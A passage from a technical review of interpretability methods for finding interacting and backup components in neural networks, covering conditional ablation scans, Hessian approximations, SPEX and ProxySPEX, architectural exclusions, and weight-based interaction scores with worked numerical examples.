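The result depends on choosing S correctly. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random triples of heads for those that best matched the name movers in damage, change in output and depth. The 16 best matches gave an average AUC of about 0.40, below chance. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers reduced the AUC from 0.94 to 0.74.

An incomplete S did much less harm. With only one name mover ablated, the AUC was still 0.94, but the signal was much weaker. Ablating a backup lowered the margin by an average of 0.046 in the intact model, 0.059 with one name mover ablated and 0.102 with all three ablated. A search that starts from one component may therefore need more prompts than one that starts from a whole group.

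Part of the measured growth comes from LayerNorm, not from backups. This step in the transformer rescales the residual stream by its current spread, so ablating a head that writes large values changes the scale of later layers' inputs. Gong and colleagues repeated the scan with the scale fixed at its value in the intact model. The backups kept 81% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to −0.030. The AUC rose to 0.983. LayerNorm can therefore create small joint effects between components that have no specific relation, and fixing its scale removes some of the resulting false candidates.

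#### How far the results generalise

Only four of CoAx's top eight heads were on the published list of backups. To test whether these eight heads compensate for the loss of the name movers, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while holding the eight at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not compensate. The margin fell by 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the eight published backups were held fixed instead. But holding eight heads chosen by a gradient method, none of them a published backup, lowered it by 1.36. A large drop in this test is therefore not enough to identify a backup.

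The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. In 12 tests covering four groups of heads, the rank correlation between CoAx's score and the measured compensation averaged 0.12. Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models, using as S four induction heads, which help to continue a repeated sequence. On average, with six model families weighted equally, ablating S together with ten heads chosen by CoAx did 6.7 times as much damage as ablating S with ten random heads. The figure was 4.2 for heads chosen by single effects and 6.9 for AtP*, a gradient method that uses only the intact model. Most of CoAx's lead over single effects comes from Qwen2.5-7B, where its ratio was 22. Without that model, CoAx averages 3.6 and single effects 4.4. A method can score well on this test by choosing any heads that matter, dormant or not, so the test provides little evidence of how well CoAx finds dormant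 backups in those models.

A correlation search needs no ablation. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their output size varied with that of the name movers across prompts, and reached an AUC of 0.93. Much of that score came from depth, because all eight backup heads are in the last three layers. Among heads in those layers, the correlation ranking scored 0.776 and CoAx scored 0.909.

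The main limit of conditional scans is that they require choosing a component to ablate first. When two components are perfect backups for each other, their single effects give no reason to choose either one.

### Replacing ablations with derivatives

Derivatives can approximate a whole row of joint effects at once. Multiply the output of each component i by a number m_i, which is 1 when the component is intact and 0 when it is ablated with zero. The output measure Y is then a function of all the m_i, and a Taylor expansion around the intact network gives

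D_i ≈ ∂Y/∂m_i

J_ij ≈ −∂²Y/∂m_i∂m_j

The first line keeps only the leading term. The second derivatives form an n-by-n matrix called the Hessian. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector that is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere gives the column for component i, which contains i's scores with every other component. Software can compute this Hessian-vector product without building the matrix, by computing the gradient of Y and then differentiating the gradient's i-th entry with respect to all the m_j. This takes a small multiple of the time of a forward pass, however many components there are. If one product takes as long as ten forward passes, scoring every pair in the dictionary of 16,384 features takes 4.6 hours instead of 155 days.

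The mixed second derivative can detect backups that the gradient alone misses. The function x + y − xy is an OR, and its gradient is zero when both inputs are 1. Its mixed second derivative is −1, which correctly predicts J = +1. Gong and colleagues proved that dormant backups can look irrelevant, but their proof covers only scores computed for one component at a time, so it doesn't apply to mixed second derivatives.

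However, the approximation is local. The earlier toy OR, 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), has the same values as x + y − xy at all four combinations of 0 and 1, so its J is also +1. But it is flat around the point where both inputs are 1, so its second derivative there is zero. The second derivative of the toy AND, ReLU(x + y − 1), is also zero there, because the function is linear near that point. In a network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, the mixed second derivative for two neurons in the same layer is zero almost everywhere. Language models mostly use smoother functions, but the Hessian still measures curvature near the network's normal state, and ablation moves the network far from that state.

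A compromise is to ablate i completely and approximate only the other component:

J_ij ≈ ∂Y/∂m_j with i ablated − ∂Y/∂m_j with i intact

This takes two gradients per prompt and covers every j. Gong and colleagues tested the same contrast with the three name movers ablated together. They used AtP, which estimates a component's effect by multiplying its activation by the gradient. AtP scored 0.650 on the intact model and 0.767 on the ablated one, but the difference between the two estimates scored 0.911. With AtP*, which repeats the gradient calculation with each layer's contribution blocked in turn, the difference scored 0.938, almost the same as CoAx. In this circuit, gradients could therefore have produced the shortlist in far fewer passes than ablation, with ablation then used to confirm it.

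A gradient captures only effects on the chosen output measure. Gong and colleagues built an artificial case in which they could vary the share of each backup's effect that lay along that measure. When the share fell from 90% to 10%, the AUC of a gradient taken after ablation fell from 0.95 to 0.59. The AUC of CoAx, which uses the whole output, stayed at 0.90.

### Decoding random groups with SPEX

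Ablating random groups requires no starting component, and each run helps to estimate every pair's Fourier coefficient. It is hard, however, to find the few large coefficients among an enormous number of possible ones. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) chooses the groups so that an algorithm can find the large coefficients without checking every possible one. The paper masks words, sentences and image patches in a model's input, but the same mathematics applies to internal components. The method assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that each involves few elements, usually no more than five.

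To choose the masks, the researcher first gives each element a random eight-bit label, with one bit for each of eight imaginary switches. Each of the 256 possible switch settings defines one mask, in which an element changes state if an odd number of the switches marked in its label are on. The researcher then runs the model with each mask and takes the Fourier transform of the outputs, which gives 256 totals.

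Every coefficient of the full expansion contributes to exactly one of these totals. A single element's coefficient contributes to the total with the same label. A pair's coefficient contributes to the total whose label has a 1 only where its members' labels differ. With three-bit labels, for example, the coefficient for the pair 011 and 110 contributes to total 101. Since few coefficients are large, many totals contain at most one large coefficient.

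To find out which elements produced a large total, the researcher picks a set of elements, reverses their state in all 256 masks and runs the model again. This changes the sign of a coefficient's contribution if its group contains an odd number of the reversed elements. Repeating this with about 5 log₂ n different sets gives each group its own sequence of signs. Kang and colleagues take the sets from a BCH code, which is an error-correcting code. The decoder can then recover the members of a group even when noise has reversed some signs, as long as the number of members plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.

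The last step separates coefficients that share a total. The researcher repeats the procedure with three independent sets of labels, because two coefficients that share a total under one labelling usually don't under another. Once the decoder has identified a coefficient, the algorithm subtracts it from its total under every labelling. This can leave another total with only one large coefficient, which the decoder can then identify. The algorithm repeats these steps until the decoder finds no new coefficients.

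The number of runs is roughly 3 × 256 × 5 log₂ n, or 26,000 for 100 elements and 38,000 for 1,000. Doubling the number of elements adds only 3,840 runs. By comparison, 1,000 elements form 499,500 pairs and about 8 trillion groups of five. The masks don't depend on earlier results, so all the runs can happen in parallel.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. SPEX's approximations predicted the model's output on new masks up to about 20% better than methods that use only single effects. For one question with 128 sentences of context, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

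Applying SPEX to thousands of neurons would be harder than the formula suggests. Single effects are also Fourier coefficients, so if several thousand neurons have sizeable single effects, these alone would be too many for the 256 totals. Using more totals requires more runs, and the number of runs grows roughly in proportion to the number of large coefficients. Kang and colleagues say that SPEX can fail when the coefficients are not sparse.

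Large groups of interchangeable components also violate the assumption. Suppose any one of 11 components is enough to keep the output at 1. The expansion then has 2,047 coefficients besides the constant, all with the same magnitude of 1/2,048. In 5,000 runs that each ablate a random half of the components, all 11 would be ablated together only two or three times. Real backups are rarely perfect substitutes, but heavy redundancy can make group ablation miss components that a conditional scan finds well.

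For small sets of components, decoding may be unnecessary. Kang and colleagues point out that a researcher can list every low-order term and fit them all with the lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero. GPT-2 small's 144 heads have only 10,296 pair terms, few enough to fit this way.

### Fewer runs with ProxySPEX

Butler and colleagues reduced the number of runs by adding a form of heredity. Their method, ProxySPEX, uses their finding that when a group of input words interacts strongly, smaller groups of those words usually do too.

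ProxySPEX first runs the model on uniformly random masks, then fits gradient boosted trees to the results. A decision tree predicts an output through a sequence of splits, each testing a condition such as whether element x is intact. Boosting adds many trees in turn, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Trees suit hierarchical interactions because a tree that has split on x can then split on y within one branch, which creates an interaction between x and y.

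The next step converts the trees into Fourier coefficients exactly. At each split on an element, the average of the two branches' expansions gives the terms without that element, and half their difference, multiplied by the element's variable, gives the terms with it. In a tree for the toy AND, x and y are coded as +1 when intact and −1 when ablated. If x is ablated, the tree predicts 0. If x is intact, the tree splits on y, and that branch has the expansion 1/2 + y/2. The average of the two branches is 1/4 + y/4, and half their difference times x is x/4 + xy/4. Adding these gives the full expansion of AND.

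Finally, ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough in two of the tasks. It then refits the coefficients it kept to the original runs if this lowers the cross-validation error.

For n elements, Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs, or about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 elements. According to their conference poster, SPEX needed 8.6 to 12.8 times as many runs as ProxySPEX to reach the same accuracy on film reviews, and 6.7 to 9.0 times as many on image captions. The saving in total time was smaller, about threefold on film reviews and fivefold on image captions, because fitting the trees also takes time.

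Boosted trees have the same weakness as any form of heredity. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten random groups of five elements, with no terms for smaller groups. The boosted trees fitted it poorly, because a tree chooses one split at a time and no single split on such a function reduces the error. An ordinary OR doesn't cause this problem, because each of its inputs has an average effect of 1/2 under random ablation.

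### Searching the results without listing every pair

Once the runs are finished, finding pairs in the results is still slow if each of the 679 million possible pair terms has to be checked. Thanei, Meinshausen and Shah (2016) describe a faster method for regression in *The xyz Algorithm for Fast Interaction Search in High-Dimensional Data*. Suppose all variables and the outcome are coded as +1 or −1. If the outcome usually equals the product of variables j and k, then the outcome multiplied by j usually equals k. The algorithm can therefore find interactions by looking for nearly identical columns in two tables, one containing the variables and the other the variables multiplied by the outcome. It reduces each column to a single number computed from a few random rows, sorts the numbers and compares only columns whose numbers match. It repeats this with new random rows to catch pairs it missed.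 Finding strong interactions takes nearly linear time in the number of variables, and finding weaker ones takes longer but still less than quadratic time. The method doesn't assume heredity. It reduces the computation after the runs, but the researcher still needs enough runs to distinguish the interaction from noise.

### Attention heads at three depths

Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX to measure how attention heads interact in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They searched layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 separately, with 96 heads in each search. Each search used 5,000 random subsets of heads. For each subset, they set the outputs of the other heads in those layers to zero and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. A search took about two and a half hours on one H100 GPU.

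The sum of the squared Fourier coefficients, which they call spectral energy, shows how much of the fitted variation comes from single heads and how much from interactions. The paper describes a marked increase in interactions in deeper layers, particularly between heads in the same layer. The poster by Butler and colleagues gives shares that agree with this:

| Layers | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
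|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

The contrast is sharper after accounting for the number of pairs. Each search covers 1,488 pairs of heads in the same layer and 3,072 pairs in different layers. If all the interaction energy belonged to pairs, an average same-layer pair would have 1.4 times the energy of an average cross-layer pair in layers 1–3, and 8 times in layers 30–32. These ratios are only a rough guide because some of the energy belongs to larger groups, but they suggest that a shortlist for the last layers should favour heads in the same layer.

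But the experiment may have created part of this pattern. After removing heads, Butler and colleagues multiplied each layer's remaining attention output by the total number of heads divided by the number retained. With 16 of 32 heads left, this doubles each head's output. Removing one head therefore strengthens the remaining heads in its layer, which makes heads in the same layer interact even if they have no other relation. This scaling doesn't directly link heads in different layers. It was the same at all three depths, so it could explain the trend only if it mattered more in late layers, which is possible.

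The trend is also the opposite of what Ma and colleagues found for sparse autoencoder features, whose effects became more additive with depth. Among other differences, Ma and colleagues removed up to 16 features at one layer and one token position, whereas Butler and colleagues removed about half of the heads in three layers. Measuring accuracy instead of logits may also have added interactions, as in Ma and colleagues' steering experiment.

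Butler and colleagues tested whether the interactions were useful in practice by using the fitted models to choose which heads to keep. They kept 50%, 66% or 83% of the heads in each group of layers and measured accuracy on the remaining 111 questions. Heads chosen with ProxySPEX consistently gave higher accuracy than those chosen by a lasso fit of single effects. The gains on the poster range from 1% to 11%, and the smaller ones are a difference of only a few questions. The largest gain was in layers 1–3, where interactions had the smallest share of the energy, so a large share doesn't by itself mean that interactions matter for choosing heads. Repeating the search without the rescaling, and with a logit margin instead of accuracy, would show how much of the within-layer share comes from the model rather than from the rescaling or the use of accuracy.

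## Which pairs the architecture allows to interact

Two components can have a joint effect only if their outputs meet in a later nonlinear step or one component feeds the other. If the architecture rules out both, J is zero on every input and the pair doesn't need testing. Some networks have many such pairs, but a transformer has very few because all its components write to a shared residual stream. Its structure is therefore mainly useful for ranking pairs.

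### Two signals that meet

Suppose i and j write to the same stream and neither reads the other's output, as with two heads in one layer. Let δ_i and δ_j be the vectors that disappear from the stream when i and j are ablated, z the stream with both ablated, and Ψ everything the network computes afterwards, up to the output measure. Then

J_ij = −[Ψ(z + δ_i + δ_j) − Ψ(z + δ_i) − Ψ(z + δ_j) + Ψ(z)]

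The brackets contain the second difference, which is nonzero only if adding δ_i changes the slope of Ψ in the direction of δ_j. A second derivative measures how fast a slope changes, and integrating it over the whole range gives

J_ij = −δ_iᵀ H̄ δ_j

where H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four streams. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this formula for a component and its bypass, which is everything else that enters the stream at the same point. A head's bypass consists of the stream from the previous layer and the other heads in its own layer. Their proof uses only the four corners and the smoothness of Ψ, so it also works for two heads in one layer.

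For example, let Ψ(z) = z². Suppose i adds 1 to the stream, j adds 2 and nothing else is present. The output is 9 with both intact, 4 without i, 1 without j and 0 without either. The drops are 5, 8 and 9, so J = 9 − 5 − 8 = −4. The formula gives the same result, since the second derivative of z² is 2 and −(1 × 2 × 2) = −4.

J is zero if ablating one of the components doesn't change that component's output, or if Ψ is affine (linear plus a constant) over the range of the four runs. It is also zero if Ψ is a sum of terms that each depend on only one of the two changes. With Ψ = z₁² + z₂², for instance, a component that writes only to the first dimension never interacts with one that writes only to the second. But components that write to different dimensions can still interact if later layers combine those dimensions. With Ψ = z₁z₂, two components that each write 1 to their own dimension have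 J = −1.

The formula also implies that the size of J is at most the length of δ_i times the length of δ_j times the largest curvature of Ψ in the parallelogram. Halving both δ_i and δ_j roughly halves the single effects but reduces J to about a quarter, so this kind of joint effect is hard to see with small interventions.

### One component that feeds another

Feeding produces a joint effect even in a linear network. Suppose i writes 2 to the stream, and j reads the stream and adds half of what it finds, so the output is 3. Ablating i removes the 2 and also leaves j with nothing to read, a drop of 3. Ablating j causes a drop of 1, and ablating both causes a drop of 3. So

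J = 3 − 3 − 1 = −1

In any linear network, the output is a sum over all the paths from input to output. With zero ablation, D_i is the total carried by the paths through i, and D_ij is the total carried by the paths through i or j. D_i + D_j counts the paths through both components twice, while D_ij counts them once, so J is minus their total. J is therefore usually negative, but it is positive when the shared paths lower the score. If j subtracted half of what it read, the drops would be 1, −1 and 1, and J would be +1. This fits the positive joint effects between S-inhibition heads and negative name movers, if the S-inhibition heads supply information that the negative heads use to push towards the wrong name.

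Influence runs only one way in such a pair. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) analyzes this for a head and the MLP in the same layer. Ablating the head changes the MLP's input, but ablating the MLP can't change the head. To first order, the change in the MLP's output is proportional to the amount removed from the head's output. Halving that amount therefore halves this part of J, whereas halving both components' changes reduces a meeting effect to a quarter.

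### Separating the two

When i comes before j, both mechanisms can contribute to the same J. One extra run separates them. Ablate i, but hold j at the output it has in the intact network, and call the result Y_hold. In the earlier notation,

J = −(F + M), where F = Y_hold − Y01 and M = Y11 − Y_hold − Y10 + Y00

F is the part due to feeding, since it measures the damage that ablating i does by changing j's output. M is the part due to meeting. The curvature formula applies to M because j's contribution no longer depends on i. In the linear example, Y_hold is 1 and Y01 is 0, so F = 1 and M = 0.

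Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the negative joint effects in the IOI circuit to feeding and the positive ones in the Greater-Than circuit to overlapping functions. Both explanations rely on the sign of J and on what was already known about the circuits. Measuring F and M would test these explanations directly.

The choice of structural prior depends on whether i feeds j or the two meet at a third part. Feeding requires a route from i to j, which may be visible in the weights that connect them. Those weights may contain no sign of the interaction when i and j meet, because meeting only requires a third part that responds to both.

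### Where signals meet in a transformer

The proof by Vaidyanathan and colleagues covers the nonlinear operations in common transformers. They offer the following meeting places:

| Step | How two signals combine |
|---|---|
| MLP neuron | The neuron adds what it reads and applies a nonlinear function to the total |
| Gated MLP (SwiGLU) | The layer multiplies two different readings of the stream |
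| Attention score | The head multiplies a query from one token by a key from another |
| Attention softmax | All the tokens a head can read compete for a total weight of 1 |
| Attention output | The head multiplies these weights by the content of each token |
| Normalisation | The layer divides the stream by a measure of its overall size |
| Final softmax | The model turns logits into probabilities |

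Two components can interact through an attention score even if they write at different tokens and in unrelated directions of the residual stream. If i supplies a query of 2 and j a key of 3, the score is 6, and ablating either or both reduces it to 0. Measured on the score, J = 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, as in an AND gate.

Normalisation makes almost all the remaining pairs interact. Suppose i writes 3 in one direction, j writes 4 in a second and the rest of the network writes 12 in a third, all perpendicular. The stream has length 13, so a later component that reads the first direction after normalisation gets 3/13 = 0.231. Without j, the length is 12.4 and the reading rises to 0.243. This gives J = +0.012, about 5% of i's single effect, even though no component reads both signals. In a real model, one component is usually a much smaller part of the stream, so the effect is weaker.

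Attention heads and MLP neurons all add to the same residual stream, as *Weight Patching* (2026) notes, so any two components that affect the prediction can interact at least in the final normalisation. Fixing the normalisation scale, as Gong and colleagues did, removes that interaction, and measuring a difference between logits avoids the final softmax. Two neurons in the last MLP layer then have exactly additive effects on the logit difference, because only linear steps remain. In GPT-2 small, this excludes 4.7 million pairs of neurons, or 0.7% of the total.

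In most pairs, one component can also feed the other. Components that run in parallel in the same layer can't feed each other, but they make up only 8% of neuron pairs and 8% of head pairs in GPT-2 small. Some models, such as Pythia, also run attention and the MLP in parallel, so a head can't feed the MLP in its own layer. Pairs that can't feed each other can still meet, which may explain some of the interactions that Butler and colleagues measured between heads in the same layer.

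### Exact exclusions

#### Causal masking

A language model's attention heads can read only the current token and earlier ones. Nothing computed at a later token can affect the prediction at an earlier one, so J is exactly zero for any pair with a member at a token after the prediction. In the last layer, only outputs at the token where the model makes its prediction can affect that prediction.

Masking also prevents a component from feeding one at an earlier token, even if the second is in a later layer. For example, a component at token 8 can't feed one at token 5. For components in two given layers, this rules out feeding in 47% of the combinations of two token positions on a 15-token prompt. Their effects can still combine at a later token, so J may not be zero. These exclusions help only when the researcher ablates components at single tokens. Ablating a head at every token, as many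 studies do, restores a route from almost every component to every later one.

#### Graph networks

A graph neural network with a linear output stage allows much stronger exclusions. It takes a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes, and each layer updates every node's vector using those of its neighbours. After ℓ layers, a node's vector depends only on nodes within ℓ steps of it, which form its receptive field. Many of these networks then add or average the node vectors and apply a linear output layer.

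Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, study interactions between input nodes, which they mask by replacing each node's features with the graph's average. They prove that a set of nodes has an interaction term of exactly zero unless a single receptive field contains the whole set, so two nodes more than 2ℓ steps apart can't interact. This holds because the output is a sum of terms that each depend on only one receptive field. This is the case in which Ψ treats two changes separately.

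GraphSHAP-IQ runs the network only for the sets of nodes that can interact. If the largest receptive field has m nodes, a graph with n nodes needs at most n × 2^m runs instead of 2^n. One molecule with 30 atoms needed 7,693 runs instead of about 1.07 billion. This reduction shrinks quickly as receptive fields grow. On a dataset of molecules that may cause mutations, the number of runs fell roughly 100,000-fold for networks with one layer, 10,000-fold with two and 100-fold with three.

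For cases where an exact calculation would take too much computation, Muschalik and colleagues added the knowledge of which terms are zero to several existing sampling methods. This substantially improved the accuracy and running time of all but one. Knowing that some pairs are additive could also help with random group ablation, since the regression would have fewer coefficients to estimate.

The exclusion depends on the linear output stage. When Muschalik and colleagues replaced it with a small two-layer network, interactions appeared between nodes that shared no receptive field, even though the two models performed about equally well. They warn that many methods for explaining graph networks assume such interactions are negligible. A transformer meets neither condition for the exclusion, because a single attention layer can give a token information from all earlier tokens, and nonlinear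 steps follow.

#### Locality as an assumption

Other methods assume that distant inputs interact weakly, without proving it from the architecture. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) gives two ways to estimate how important each word is to a prediction. An exact Shapley value averages the word's effect over all subsets of the other words. L-Shapley uses only subsets of the words within k places, and C-Shapley uses only unbroken sequences of words in that neighbourhood. With k = 2, L-Shapley needs about 1,600 runs of the model for 100 words, whereas the exact calculation would need 2^100.

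The guarantee for L-Shapley requires a set of nearby words, including the word in question, such that this word carries almost no information about words outside the set, whichever other words in the set are already known. This must hold both when the model's answer is known and when it is not. If at most ε of information remains in each case, the expected error is at most 4ε. A pronoun, though, may refer to a name fifty words earlier, and a transformer can connect the two in one step. Ranking pairs of words by distance is therefore reasonable, but excluding distant pairs would miss some real interactions without warning.

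#### Compiled programs

Tracr compiles short, human-written programs into transformer weights. It stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Changes to two variables can therefore interact only if some operation depends on both, such as one that compares two counts.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each component and its bypass in 129 compiled programs. In 99 programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where changing the component affected the output.

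These figures cover only meeting, because the measurement lets every later component respond normally and never ablates two components of the same chain. Two steps can still have a joint effect when one feeds the other, so an additive bypass doesn't show that every pair is additive, even in these programs.

Trained models usually represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the features share directions. A pair search that works well on compiled programs may depend on each variable having its own part of the stream, which isn't the case in a language model.

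### Why small changes look additive

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) found that attention heads in GPT-2 had almost independent effects on gender bias. They used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They changed "she" to "he", recorded each head's attention weights, and inserted these weights into runs on the original sentence, first for one head at a time and then for all heads together. Across several sizes of GPT-2, the sum of the separate effects differed from the combined effect by 0.7% to 11.3%.

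Vig and colleagues also found that each head had about the same effect whether the rest of the model was processing the original sentence or the changed one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this with the curvature formula. Changing one pronoun barely changes a head's output or its bypass, and the interaction is bounded by the product of these two small changes. Any smooth network looks nearly additive if the two prompts are similar enough, so the result doesn't show that the heads would stay independent under a larger change.

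This doesn't fully explain why the sum over heads was close to the combined effect. Using similar prompts reduces interactions between heads whose outputs meet more than interactions in which one head feeds another, so chains of heads should still have made the two differ. One reason they didn't may be that the important heads were in nearby layers, which limits the chains they can form. When Vig and colleagues added heads one by one, each time choosing the one that increased the effect most, the first six were all in layers 4 and 5.

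Corruption and restoration can also rank heads differently even when their effects are nearly additive. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between the two rankings on subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, but only 0.603 on a gender-bias task from Vig and colleagues.

Individual neurons gave a very different result. Here "neuron" means one entry of a word's vector at one layer, and the change to the prompt was larger, for example from "nurse" to "man". In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate effects added up to 4.0, but changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons strongly reinforce one another.

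Much of this difference could come from the output measure. The study divides the probability of "he" by the probability of "she" and reports the relative change in this ratio. Adding to the difference between the two logits multiplies the ratio. An effect of 112.3 means that the ratio grew 113-fold, which is a shift of 4.7 in the logit difference. If many neurons each added a small part of that shift, their separate effects on the ratio would sum to about 4.7, close to the reported 4.0. This is only a rough check because both figures are averages over many prompts. The match is also worse for the largest model, where the same calculation gives 5.4 and the reported sum is 2.9. Still, the check suggests that the neurons interact mainly through the final softmax, an interaction that measuring logits would avoid.

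The architecture can also limit the size of interactions by making each block's change small. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) proves this for residual networks in which a factor λ multiplies every block's output. If the network is smooth and its derivatives are bounded, the interaction term for a set of k blocks has a bound proportional to λ^k. Halving λ therefore halves the bound for a single block, quarters it for a pair and reduces it to an eighth for a triple. The bound also holds when one block feeds another, because λ scales both the first block's output and the second block's response to it. The result supports searching for pairs before triples in networks where each block makes a small change, but it doesn't identify which pairs interact strongly.

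### Can a bound rank the pairs?

The ideal structural prior would be an upper bound on |J| that researchers could compute without testing the pair. They could exclude every pair whose bound is below the smallest effect of interest, and might use the bounds to rank the rest. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) takes a step towards such a bound for components in different layers.

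He starts by imagining that both components are removed gradually, by fractions t₁ and t₂. If H(t₁, t₂) is the resulting output, then

J = −∫∫ ∂²H/∂t₁∂t₂ dt₁ dt₂

with both fractions running from 0 to 1. This formula is exact and includes both feeding and meeting. To turn it into a bound, one has to know how strongly a change in the stream passes through the layers between the two components. The missing piece was the response of an attention head, which Khemais derives for a change at one earlier token. Let p be the head's attention to that token, v the token's value vector, a the head's current output, q the query, W_V and W_K the value and key weights, and d the size of the query. The derivative of the head's output with respect to the token's normalised vector is

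p W_V + p (v − a)(W_Kᵀq)ᵀ / √d

The first term is the change in the content the head copies from the token, and the second is the change in the attention the token receives. Both are proportional to p, so a token that receives almost no attention has almost no influence on the head's output.

Khemais bounds the size of this derivative in two ways, one using the activations from a real run and the other using only the weights. He tested both bounds at 12 sites in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, pairing each of six heads with two earlier tokens. At each site, he made 24 small random changes and measured the largest response.

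| Bound | Violations | Bound divided by largest measured response |
|---|---|---|
| Uses activations | 0 of 12 | 12 to 111, median 71 |
| Uses weights only | 0 of 12 | Median 170,000, up to 4.2 million |

The test makes both bounds look looser than they are, because it uses only 24 random directions in a stream with 1,536 dimensions. These are unlikely to come close to the direction that affects a head most, so the largest measured response is probably well below the true maximum. For the same reason, finding no violations is weaker evidence for the bounds than it appears.

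Neither bound can yet rank pairs. Each applies to only one head and one token. Khemais thinks multiplying such bounds across several layers would probably give a loose result, but he did not test this. His plan for completing the bound mainly covers feeding. Unless the later component writes directly to a linear output, the two signals can still meet afterwards, and bounding that effect requires the curvature of all the remaining layers.

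For a single layer, the looseness of the activation-based bound varied ninefold among the 12 sites. A loose bound can still rank pairs correctly if it is equally loose for all of them, but this much variation is large compared with the differences in joint effect that have been measured. Khemais also measured the actual joint effect of one head and one MLP layer on each of three IOI prompts. Relative to the sum of the sizes of the two single effects, it was 0.066, 0.124 and 0.327, a fivefold range. A bound whose looseness varies ninefold could easily put pairs that differ by this much in the wrong order.

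The bound also doesn't give the sign of the interaction, so it can't distinguish a backup from a component that feeds another. Khemais looked for a rule that would predict the sign from the two single effects and found none. He thinks the sign depends on how the signal from the first component aligns with what the second responds to, which the single effects don't measure. The weights contain part of this information because they determine which directions each component writes to and reads from.

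## Reading candidate pairs from the weights into shared neurons

A neuron can combine two signals only if it receives both, and its input weights show how strongly it responds to each. Two components are therefore a candidate pair if both connect strongly to the same neuron and that neuron strongly affects the output. This criterion was first applied to the inputs of small networks, and a later version also uses activations and applies it to dictionary features. Some layers are designed so that the weights determine the joint effect exactly.

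### Neural Interaction Detection

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) introduces Neural Interaction Detection (NID), a method for finding interactions in a dataset by training a network to predict the outcome and reading the interactions from its weights.

NID starts by training the network with an L1 penalty, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero. Without a penalty like this, nearly all weights are nonzero, so every pair of inputs shares nearly every neuron. In one version, each input also has its own small network, whose output is added to the main network's output. These small networks can absorb the inputs' individual effects, which the main network might otherwise mix together.

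The next step is to compute how much each neuron in the first hidden layer can influence the output:

a = |w|ᵀ |W_L| ⋯ |W_2|

The vector w contains the output weights, W_ℓ contains the weights into layer ℓ, and the bars mean the absolute value of each weight. The entry a_k is the total strength of all paths from neuron k to the output. In a ReLU network, changing the neuron's activation by 1 can't change the output by more than a_k.

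The score of a pair is then

S_ij = Σ_k a_k min(|w_ki|, |w_kj|)

where w_ki is the weight from input i into neuron k. The formula uses the smaller weight because a strong connection from one input creates no interaction if the other input is barely connected. Tsang and colleagues compared six kinds of average, from the maximum to the minimum, and the minimum recovered the most true interactions before the first false one.

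Finally, NID ranks the pairs and chooses a cutoff. It fits a new model with one small network per input and one per selected interaction, adding interactions in order of rank until the model predicts held-back data as well as the original network. For California house prices, two interactions closed 99% of the gap between a model without interactions and the original network. The top-ranked pair was longitude and latitude. A researcher who can ablate components doesn't need to fit this model, because they can test as many of the top-ranked pairs as their resources allow and see which ones act jointly.

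For example, take a network with three inputs and two hidden neurons:

| | Weight from x₁ | Weight from x₂ | Weight from x₃ | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The scores are

- Pair 12: 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.30
- Pair 23: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.58
- Pair 13: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.18

Pair 12 ranks first because neuron 1 reads both inputs strongly and has the greater influence.

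The same formula works for components of a transformer if w_ki is the virtual weight, the component's writing direction multiplied by the neuron's reading weights. The dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, and scoring them all against 3,072 neurons takes about 412 billion comparisons. A modern graphics processor can do this in minutes, whereas testing the pairs would take 155 days.

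### What the score leaves out

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the NID score is an upper bound on |J| when ablation changes each input from 1 to 0. In a single neuron, if the input with the smaller weight in magnitude has a positive weight b, removing it lowers the neuron's output by between 0 and b, whether or not the other input is present. For that neuron, J is the difference between these two drops, so |J| can't exceed b. The same argument works for a negative weight. Multiplying each neuron's bound by the neuron's influence and summing over neurons gives the NID score.

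The actual J can be far below the bound because it also depends on the neurons' biases, the constants added to their totals. The score doesn't include them. These are the joint effects in the example network when all three inputs start at 1:

| Biases of neurons 1 and 2 | J₁₂ | J₂₃ | J₁₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and −2 | −1.30 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| 0 and −1.2 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
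| NID score | 1.30 | 0.58 | 0.18 |

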